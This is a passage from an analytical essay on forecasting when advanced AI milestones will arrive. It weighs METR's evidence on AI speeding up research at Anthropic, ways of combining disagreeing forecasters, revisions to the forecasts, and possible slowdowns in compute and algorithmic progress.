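Tadepalli at first largely confirmed METR's findings in an explainer, then became less comfortable with that position. One reason is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speedup, but did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in the help from AI. If the effects multiply, that would reduce the speedup left to explain from METR's 1.9 times to about 1.5 times.

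Tadepalli thinks that such growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. METR's explanation would then be partly right, since AI would indirectly cause the extra experiments. But a company has to keep buying or reallocating chips to sustain that contribution, so a forecaster shouldn't extrapolate it as if it were self-improvement. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving abilities, but Anthropic dropped the check midway.

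His second objection concerns the staff estimates. The 12-fold figure came from informal polls in which employees chose an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. Tadepalli had earlier calculated that a sevenfold speed-up would be enough to explain most of the acceleration. He now thinks even that is implausible, because it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best AI models.

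Estimates of how much AI speeds up work depend on how the speed-up is defined. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt examines an earlier staff estimate and defines a fourfold speed-up as AI being as useful as having employees do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. In April 2026 he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. Staff may instead be thinking of the tasks that went best. Tadepalli reviewed METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, but he doesn't believe that all his work is five times as fast.

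OpenAI asked its researchers a more concrete question, which was how much of their team's computing power or headcount they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answers were 30% of computing power or 40% of headcount. Tadepalli calculates that this means AI speeds up researchers by a factor of about 1.3, but overall progress by a factor of only 1.10 to 1.12. These answers leave out the help GPT-5.2 already provided, and OpenAI's experience may differ from Anthropic's. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

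There are good reasons to distrust self-reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. Direct tests of software developers have found much smaller effects. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer with AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time and new recruits 4% less, though neither confidence interval excluded zero. The later trial probably understates the time saved, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part.

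Counting lines of code doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, METR (2026) showed that the same increase could come from a coding speed-up of at least 23 times if extra code has little value, or from a much smaller one if it has a lot.

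METR's doubled pace doesn't depend on the emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The growth of the estimates may also be more reliable than their level, because constant exaggeration doesn't change the growth rate. Tadepalli's objection most weakens Cotra's comparison, which seemed to confirm METR's result independently. Without the polls, the 80% share rests mainly on evidence that outsiders can't see.

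In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Tadepalli adds that DeepMind had nevertheless closed much of the public gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that if better internal models were the key to fast progress, DeepMind, whose internal models were weaker, should have fallen further behind.

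Catching up may be easier than leading, so this isn't decisive. Google DeepMind's message has also changed. The News International (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, but this one is more recent. AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic meaningfully, but a figure as high as 1.7 is uncertain, and nobody has shown the same acceleration across the industry.

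### Why a narrow date for SAR may not carry over

Even if all of Anthropic's figures are accurate, they are mainly evidence about the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone. In the AI Futures Model, getting from SAR to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) takes more of the same research, so faster research shortens that step too. Mowshowitz also expects TED-AI to follow SAR quickly, because a company could use a SAR to build better AI.

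Tadepalli thinks METR's findings are irrelevant to this step. He finds it plausible that tasks without clear right answers will hold AI back, but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position. Anthropic's index can't settle the question because most of its benchmarks have clear answers and METR's assessment doesn't establish how far the gains extend to broader work.

The division at the start of this section works only for obstacles that more effective compute can overcome. If TED-AI also needs data from factories, hospitals or laboratories, part of the wait depends on how quickly people can collect it. Suppose collecting the data takes between one and eight years. That seven-year range remains even if effective compute grows a hundredfold in the meantime.

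## What evidence supports a broad forecast?

The best-known argument for a broad forecast is that well-informed people still disagree about the date by decades. Ord makes this argument in a March 2026 essay for Forethought and concludes that nobody should be confident in a narrow range. When two equally informed people disagree, each is closer to the truth about half the time, but someone with a narrow forecast must give the other person very little chance of being right.

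Forecasters still disagree about AI timelines, even though their forecasts have shortened. The average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five within a five-year period, and AI researchers' dates came about 30% closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Ord doesn't accuse either side of ignoring the evidence. The forecasters come from different fields, and he doubts that any one person can judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

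His other argument is that many of these people are individually very unsure. In early 2026, a reader who trusted only Kokotajlo, whose dates were among the earliest, would still have had an 80% interval spanning more than 20 years. This argument has been weaker since November, because that reader would now have a fairly narrow forecast for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The case for a broad forecast therefore depends more on the disagreement among forecasters.

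### Unequal experts who talk to each other

Ord's half-the-time rule applies only to people who are equally well informed, and AI forecasters aren't. Someone who has worked with a company's unreleased models has seen evidence that most survey respondents haven't. Weighting forecasters unequally shrinks the right tail but doesn't remove it. If a reader trusts one forecaster nine times as much as another, and the second puts half of their probability after 2040, the reader should put at least 5% there.

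The experts' forecasts are also not independent. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that the gain from AI coding help was doubling about every three and a half months. Lifland and colleagues explain that Kokotajlo instead chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. Kokotajlo's estimate of the current speed-up also drew on an unpublished estimate by Greenblatt. Treating the three experts' opinions as separate therefore counts some of Greenblatt's judgement more than once.

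Averaging forecasts removes less error when the forecasters' errors are correlated. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*) times that of a single forecaster. With ten independent forecasters, averaging removes about two-thirds of the error. With a correlation of 0.6, it removes only a fifth. Agreement among people who read the same charts is therefore a poor reason for a narrow forecast. Similarly, twenty sceptics who all rely on one argument provide much less evidence for a late date than twenty independent sceptics would.

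Greenblatt thinks most people should work on scenarios in which AI arrives early, but he agrees with Ord that a forecast should span a wide range. They disagree about how deferring to other experts changes that forecast. In his reply to Ord, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Taking other experts' views into account made his forecast a bit wider and its median somewhat later, but it also raised his probability of very early arrival, as one should expect when some of those experts predict earlier dates than one's own.

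### Combining two forecasts

How far disagreement widens a forecast depends on how the reader combines the opinions. The table shows two lognormal forecasts, with spreads of 0.6 and 0.3, and three ways of combining them with equal weight.

| | Median | 80% interval | Chance within 2 years | Chance of more than 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 3 years | 1.4 to 6.5 years | 25% | 0.4% |
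| Second forecaster | 12 years | 8.2 to 17.6 years | Almost 0% | 23% |
| Average the probabilities | 7.6 years | 1.8 to 15.5 years | 12% | 12% |
| Average the dates | 7.5 years | 4.8 to 12.1 years | Under 0.1% | 3% |
| Geometric average of the curves | 9.1 years | 5.6 to 14.8 years | Under 0.1% | 9% |

Averaging the probabilities means taking the midpoint, for each date, between the two forecasters' chances of arrival by then. The resulting interval is nearly 14 years wide, compared with about five for the first forecaster and nine for the second. Ord recommends this kind of mixture. It suits a reader who thinks one of the forecasters is roughly right but can't tell which. The combined median is a bad summary, though, because it falls in a gap where neither forecaster expects the milestone.

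Averaging the dates means taking the midpoint between the two forecasters' 10% dates, between their medians, and so on. The new interval is as wide as the average of the old ones, however much the forecasters disagree. The geometric average multiplies the heights of the two curves at each date, takes the square root and rescales the result so that it adds up to 100%. It favours dates that both forecasters consider possible and gives more weight to the more confident one. Both rules almost erase the first forecaster's one-in-four chance of arrival within two years, while averaging the probabilities keeps half of it.

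Disagreement between forecasters supports a broad forecast mainly when it comes from someone being wrong, rather than from people knowing different things. If two forecasters had collected separate evidence and each had weighed it well, the reader should combine the evidence itself, and the result could be narrower than either forecast. Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement seems more likely to come from one of them being wrong, because they have heard each other's reasons and still disagree about whether AI can keep improving itself without more computing power.

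### Allowing for a mistaken model

A model's output shows how uncertain the date is if the model is right. The forecaster still has to allow for the chance that it isn't:

overall forecast = (weight on the model × the model's forecast) + (remaining weight × the forecast if the model is wrong)

Halstead cut his model's August probabilities for the automated coder (AC) by about as much as he would have if he had assigned a one-in-eight chance to some unforeseen obstacle that delays AC beyond 2035.

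He allowed for the model overestimating or underestimating the wait between AC and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). In each simulation he randomly chose to cap the wait at two, five or ten years, or not to cap it, because the model ignores the help AI could give in designing and making chips. He also included a 25% chance of a minimum wait of six months, in case real research has bottlenecks that the model leaves out.

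Lifland adjusted the AC forecast in only one direction, making it later. The model behind *AI 2027* had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than AC, and Lifland had moved his own median to 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. By August 2026 he was glad he had done so, and he moved the new model's date back too, though by less. Three months later, METR's findings suggested that the new model had predicted progress that was too slow. A forecaster who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has reason to spread probability both earlier and later, because a later median only allows for the possibility that the model's date is too early.

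The August update also shows how agreement between methods can mislead. The group dated AC by extending three trends, in coding speed-up, task length and company revenue, and then combined the results as a weighted mixture. Kokotajlo got nearly the same answer from all three and became slightly more confident. But he had guessed the settings for all three, and each trend fixed only one threshold inside the same larger model, so the matching answers couldn't test the assumptions that all three shared. The three authors acknowledged they might have leaned towards settings that confirmed their existing views.

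Ord also has more basic doubts about trend models. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), he says that AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. He also notes that progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer, because AI can then practise the same problem repeatedly. That method is impractical for tasks like running a café, since AI would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned to run a profitable one.

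That interview took place in July, before AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. Mathematical answers can be checked, so those results fit Ord's account and provide little evidence about cafés. But they make it harder to argue that AI research will resist automation, since many of its experiments also produce measurable results.

### Starting from the length of the effort

A forecaster who distrusts every forecasting model can start with little more than the number of years people have been trying to build advanced AI. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, developed this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson's is "semi-informative" because it uses the history of the effort but deliberately ignores how capable AI has become.

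The simplest version treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success. The forecaster guesses the chance in the first year, *p*, and lowers it with each failure. After *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is:

1 ÷ (*n* + 1/*p*)

Davidson counted from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field. He favoured a chance of about 1 in 300 that AGI would be developed in the first year, based on how often other ambitious research goals had succeeded. After 64 years of failure, that gives 1 in 364 for the next year, and about 4% from 2020 to 2036. He also tried counting research effort and computing power instead of years. Both were growing fast, so these versions gave higher figures. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%.

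The width of this forecast doesn't depend on the first guess. If the formula gives a median wait of *M* years, there is a 10% chance that the wait is shorter than *M*/9 years and a 10% chance that it is longer than 9*M*. The upper end of the 80% interval is therefore always 81 times the lower end, compared with 33 times for Ord's. Under an 18th-century rule by Laplace, which starts from even odds in the first year, the interval in 2026 would run from 8 to 639 years, with a median of 71.

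A forecaster who knows nothing about AI except its age should therefore have an extremely broad forecast, and needs evidence to justify a narrower one. There is now a great deal of evidence, and Davidson takes it into account. In *Updates from METR report* (November 2026), he moved strongly towards earlier dates because METR's findings implied that AI was already speeding up research more than he had expected and was also improving faster.

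### Nineteen months of revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes revisions to its forecasts, so readers can check how stable they have been. These are its medians for TED-AI. The April 2026 dates are approximate because the project described that change only as about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
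| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI was slowing some developers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress behind *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |
| November 2026 | Around 2028 | Around 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

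Kokotajlo pushed his median more than two years later, then returned it to roughly where it had started. Lifland pushed his about four years later, then pulled it seven years earlier. Their reasons included both new measurements and judgements about what the measurements meant. In April 2026, for instance, Kokotajlo was so impressed by a new Claude model that he cut the task length he thought AC would require from three years to one.

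Forecasts have changed even more over longer periods. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2030 by November 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, partly because he suspected that people who work on AI safety are drawn to early dates.

Other forecasters changed their dates in the same direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks public forecasts and finds that in 2023 and 2024, people generally moved their dates earlier. In 2025, only Benjamin Todd did so, while others moved theirs later. Everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

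### Scoring the forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress, which tests their accuracy in a way that revisions cannot. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

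| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
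| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most, but his forecasts for the first two were still far off. He did better on task length, where his prediction of six hours by the end of 2026 looked on track in October. His revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

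One of Todd's explanations is that he often chose a number halfway between two trends. In early 2025, progress had been unusually fast for about a year, and it was unclear whether this would last or the older, slower trend would return. The faster trend continued. When combining two such forecasts, the midpoint can be a reasonable median, but only if the interval around it is wide enough to include both trends.

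These results are a reason to give superforecasters less weight on AI than their record in geopolitics would suggest. This affects the late end of the forecasts, because the superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave one of the latest medians, 2047. But they don't predict later dates than the experts on every question. They expected AI to complete eight-hour coding tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

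### What large revisions reveal

A coherent forecaster can't expect their probability for a fixed date to move in a known direction. Someone who gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, but expects to say 40% next month, already has reason to say 40% today. Mowshowitz criticized the November revisions on these grounds, asking what people had expected to read in a METR report from inside Anthropic. A median can still drift predictably, because each year without the milestone pushes it a little later.

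Coherence also limits how much a forecaster should expect to move in total. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin derived a test from this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero once the answer is known. For a coherent forecaster:

expected sum of squared changes in *p* = expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*)

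At 20%, the uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, then to 50% again has made three changes of 0.3, whose squares sum to 0.27. That is more movement than a coherent forecaster would expect before the question is settled. One such path could be chance, but repeated paths like this would suggest that the forecaster overreacts to news or starts out too confident.

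The same reasoning works for dates, with the variance of the forecast in place of *p*(1 − *p*). Between January and November 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved twice, by about a year and a half each time. If we treat medians as means, the squares of these moves add up to about 4.5, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about two years and an 80% interval of a little over five years. Lifland's larger moves correspond to an 80% interval of about 15 years.

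Kokotajlo's interval in January was more than 20 years wide, so by this rough test his revisions don't show that it was too narrow. But they are a reason to doubt anyone who was sure of the date to within a year or two, since one of the best-informed forecasters moved his estimate by more than that in ten months.

A very wide interval can still be too narrow on one side. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for AC covered more than 43 years, but he gave only a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027. In November, Lifland and colleagues all expected SAR, a harder milestone, during 2027. If they are right, Lifland's August forecast put too little probability on the following year and too much on later decades.

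### Wider, or only earlier?

That suggests an opposing reading of the record, that if forecasters keep underestimating AI, they should move their dates earlier rather than widen their forecasts. Widening would also put more probability on late dates, which the errors don't justify. Todd's results are good evidence for this view, especially in mathematics and coding, where the misses were large and nearly all in the same direction.

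Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments that AI might be able to complete eight-hour coding tasks half the time by August 2025. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but without the very large jumps he had considered possible. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress overall than occurred, as Lifland and colleagues confirmed in August 2026.

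Many of the underestimates also share a cause. Forecasters who expected the faster trend to fade would have been too low on mathematics, programming and task length all at once, so these misses may amount to one surprise. Lifland's experience is a warning against correcting too confidently for the last error. He moved his forecast later because an earlier model had overestimated the speed of progress, and progress was then faster than he expected.

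For abilities with checkable answers, including much of AI research, the record supports earlier dates. It can't test the right tail, because forecasts about the 2040s can't be checked yet. A forecaster can respond to both facts by bringing the early dates forward by a larger proportion than the late ones. Suppose the median moves from five years away to two, and the upper end of the 80% interval from 30 years to 20. Both dates are earlier, but the upper end is now ten times the median instead of six, so the forecast is proportionally broader.

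The case for keeping a long tail is even stronger when forecasting what will happen rather than what is technically feasible. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions mostly held up, but its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. *AI 2027* made a similar error in predicting that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which hadn't happened by August. Whether governments or companies slow AI down is a political question, and forecasters have a much worse record on political questions than on technical ones.

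## Could the chance be high for a few years and then fall?

A forecast can have a tall peak in the next few years and a long, low tail after it. Someone with this forecast thinks advanced AI may well arrive soon, but that if it doesn't, the hazard rate will drop and the wait could be long. The usual reason is that companies have improved AI by rapidly increasing the money, chips and electricity they put into it, and they can't keep that up for many more years.

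### Why growth might slow around 2030

Benjamin Todd made this argument in March 2025. He expected a leading training run to cost about $10 billion by 2028, which the largest technology companies could afford. The data centres for a run ten times larger would cost hundreds of billions, and those for a run ten times larger again would cost trillions. Electricity was a similar problem. At 2025 rates of chip sales, AI chips would use about 4% of US electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would use about 40%. Todd concluded that growth in computing power would probably slow between 2028 and 2032. If AI couldn't contribute substantially to AI research by then, the yearly chance of reaching that point would fall. He thought the odds of AI getting there in time were roughly even, though his estimate varied from day to day between 30% and 80%.

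Patel (2025) wrote in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* that "it's either this decade or bust," though by "bust" he meant only a lower probability of AGI per year. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought limits on chips, electricity and the size of the economy would all prevent that from continuing beyond 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and he expected researchers to have already found the easiest improvements.

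Both men now expect faster progress. In October 2026, Todd wrote that the four methods he had expected to drive progress until 2028 were all still working: larger base models, training by trial and error, longer thinking time, and software that lets models carry out long tasks. By November, Patel had moved his forecast much earlier. Neither change tests the prediction of a slowdown, which is about years that haven't happened yet, but a slowdown matters less if AI reaches the milestone first.

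### How a slowdown changes the curve

Suppose a milestone requires zero to six factors of ten more effective compute than today's level, with every value in that range equally likely. In one case, effective compute grows by a factor of ten every year. In the other, growth slows after year 4, so that each further factor of ten takes four years.

| | Steady growth | Slower after year 4 |
|---|---|---|
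| 10% chance of arrival by | 0.6 years | 0.6 years |
| Median | 3 years | 3 years |
| 90% chance of arrival by | 5.4 years | 9.6 years |
| Mean | 3 years | 4 years |
| Hazard rate in the fourth year | 33% | 33% |
| Hazard rate in the fifth year | 50% | 12.5% |

The 90% date corresponds to 5.4 factors of ten. With the slowdown, the first four take four years and the remaining 1.4 take 5.6 years, for a total of 9.6 years.

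The slowdown doesn't change the median, because AI passes the halfway point, three factors of ten, a year before growth slows. A slowdown only affects the chance of arrival after the slowdown begins. If growth slowed after year 2 instead, the median would double from three years to six, and the 90% date would move to 15.6 years. Two forecasters who disagree completely about the 2030s can therefore give the same median, as long as both put it before the slowdown.

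A forecaster who gives the later slowdown only a 50% chance can combine the two columns. The median is still three years, and the 90% date becomes 7.2 years.

In this example the hazard rate starts to climb again after its drop because the forecaster is certain that six factors of ten will be enough. Someone who doubts that current methods can reach the milestone would expect the hazard rate to keep falling, even if growth never slowed. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that current methods are enough. If they are, the milestone has a 40% chance of arriving each year. If it needs a new idea, the yearly chance is 4%. The overall chance in the first year is about 26%. After five years without success, the forecaster has much less confidence in current methods, and the chance for the sixth year is below 9%. The median is under three years, but there is an 18% chance of waiting more than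 twenty.

### Is growth in computing power slowing?

Sales of AI chips are growing more slowly than they were. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The 2023 figure reflected a surge after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

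The leading companies' spending is growing faster than that. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If that rate kept quadrupling annually, it would pass $2.5 trillion by autumn 2029. Chip supply also limits this growth. A company that started with a tenth of the world's AI computing power would own all of it in about five years if its own computing power quadrupled every year while the world's grew 2.5-fold.

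Money may run out later than Todd and Patel expected in 2025. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that a megawatt of computing capacity costs about $10–15 million, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. The company can spend the difference on training. There is also little sign of a power limit at the largest sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

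Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. This was largely because newer chips are better suited to running agents, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. If AI companies mainly need more AI workers to make progress, their most important input is still growing very quickly, but if they mainly need to run more experiments, the 2.6-fold figure is the better guide. Customers also compete for the same chips, and Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

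A single large increase in spending can also produce a burst of progress that a company can't repeat. Todd raised this possibility for Anthropic in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, so it was probably much larger. METR later ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, which makes this explanation less likely.

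### Would algorithms slow down too?

How much the hazard rate falls also depends on whether algorithms can keep improving when computing power grows more slowly.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they can't. In their model, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and improvements get harder to find. If the computing power for experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithms settle into improving at a rate proportional to it. Time horizons, the lengths of coding task AI can complete, depend on algorithms and training compute together. This leads to a simple rule:

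growth rate of time horizons = constant × growth rate of computing power for research and training

If growth in computing power halves, so does growth in time horizons. Even if a company's number of human researchers kept growing at the old rate, growth in time horizons would still fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

The rule requires each tenfold increase in training compute to multiply the time horizon by the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of different sizes built with the same algorithms. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied time horizons by about 2.8. The fit was good, but the gains were slightly smaller for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

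They then applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones suffer longer delays because more of the remaining progress happens after growth slows. If the tailing-off is real, the delays would be longer still.

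Progress since November 2025 has made those dates too late. They assumed that time horizons double every seven months. According to Todd, AI reached a time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability in April 2026, and a month of work (about 167 hours) is nearly six doublings beyond that. At the old pace, AI would reach a month in autumn 2029, well into the slowdown. If time horizons double every four months, it would do so in early 2028, about when the slowdown begins, and would mostly avoid the delay.

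*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the best evidence that algorithms matter more than the size of training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that better algorithms had produced most of the recent gains in ability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

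This weakens the claim that progress must slow once training runs stop growing. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic found its better algorithms while its spending on computing was quadrupling every year, so we can't tell from its record how fast algorithms would improve without that growth.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. An older estimate for 2012 to 2023 was threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, but it measures how much less compute later models need to match an ability that AI already has, which may be much easier than reaching a new one.

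Small experiments suggest slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains amount to only about 1.9-fold a year. Their largest runs used about ten million times less computing power than a run of 10^26 operations, and some algorithms help much more at large scale.

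Scale-dependent algorithms are another reason progress could slow when growth in computing power slows, since part of their benefit comes from training runs getting bigger. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so the measurements would include little of the benefit of scale.

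The table shows how much the growth of effective compute depends on the link between computing power and algorithms. It gives this growth in factors of ten a year, using Epoch AI's estimates of fivefold annual growth in training compute and sixfold algorithmic progress. The last column extends the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues to these figures, assuming that computing power for experiments slows as much as training compute.

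| Annual growth in training compute | Algorithms keep their pace | Algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5-fold, like recent chip sales | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| None | 0.8 | 0 |

If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales do now, progress would slow by between a fifth and a little over two-fifths. For progress to fall to a quarter of its current pace, as in the earlier example, training compute would have to grow by only 50% a year and algorithmic progress would have to slow with it. The current evidence therefore supports a moderate slowdown better than a collapse.

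AI could also make up for some of the lost growth by doing more of the research. METR's finding that AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic makes this more plausible. Whitfill and colleagues' model rules it out by assuming that computing power is the only constraint on finding better algorithms. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about the same point. Someone who sides with Kokotajlo should expect the hazard rate to fall less, or not at all if AI takes over the research before growth in computing power slows.

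### Crashes, wars and deliberate slowdowns

Growth could also slow because of events that have little to do with limits on chips or power. These events affect a forecast in different ways, so it helps to estimate them separately.

A financial contraction is most likely if AI disappoints investors, in which case it would lengthen a wait that was already long. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) describes a future in which AI research isn't fully automated until 2035, perhaps after current methods reach their limits and a brief "AI winter" follows. Existing data centres could keep running after a crash, so the available computing power might stop growing without falling much.

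A war over Taiwan could happen even if AI were progressing well. Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and Todd thought in 2025 that a conflict there could delay AI by several years. But a deliberate slowdown becomes more likely when AI looks close and dangerous, so it would mainly reduce the chance of arrival in the years when that chance would otherwise be highest.

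A temporary halt changes the curve differently from a lasting fall in growth, because it delays every later date by the length of the halt and the hazard rate then returns to its old level. In the earlier example with steady growth, a two-year halt at the end of year 2 would move the median from 3 years to 5 and the 90% date from 5.4 to 7.4.

Many prominent forecasts leave out deliberate slowdowns. When Lifland and colleagues said in November that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, they were "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To turn such a conditional forecast into an overall one, a reader has to add the other case:

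overall chance = (chance of no slowdown × chance of arrival without one) + (chance of a slowdown × chance of arrival despite it)

Suppose a forecaster thinks SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. Accounting for a possible slowdown therefore moves the forecaster's median past the end of 2027, even though their view of the technology hasn't changed.

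The right tail can change even more. If the chance of arrival after 2035 is 5% without a slowdown and 40% with one, the overall chance is about 14%, nearly three times the figure without a slowdown. The effect depends heavily on how long the slowdown lasts. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that their proposed limit on computing power for improving AI, if it began in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. A delay of that length would greatly reduce the chance of arrival in 2027 but add little to the chance of arrival after 2035, whereas a lasting international ban could add a great deal.

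A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown may still allow for a crash or a war, so readers need to know whether it does. The right forecast also depends on the decision. A government deciding whether to slow AI down needs the conditional forecast, because it needs to know what would happen without a slowdown, while a university deciding whether to start a ten-year training programme needs the overall forecast.

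## When does the shape of the forecast change the best decision?

A government or university that has settled on a forecast still has to turn it into a choice between plans. The standard method is to estimate how much good each plan would do if the AI arrived at each possible date, multiply each estimate by the chance of arrival then, and add up the results:

expected value of a plan = sum over all dates of (chance of arrival then × value of the plan if AI arrives then)

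The median appears nowhere in this formula. Two forecasts with the same median can therefore lead to different choices, though often they don't.

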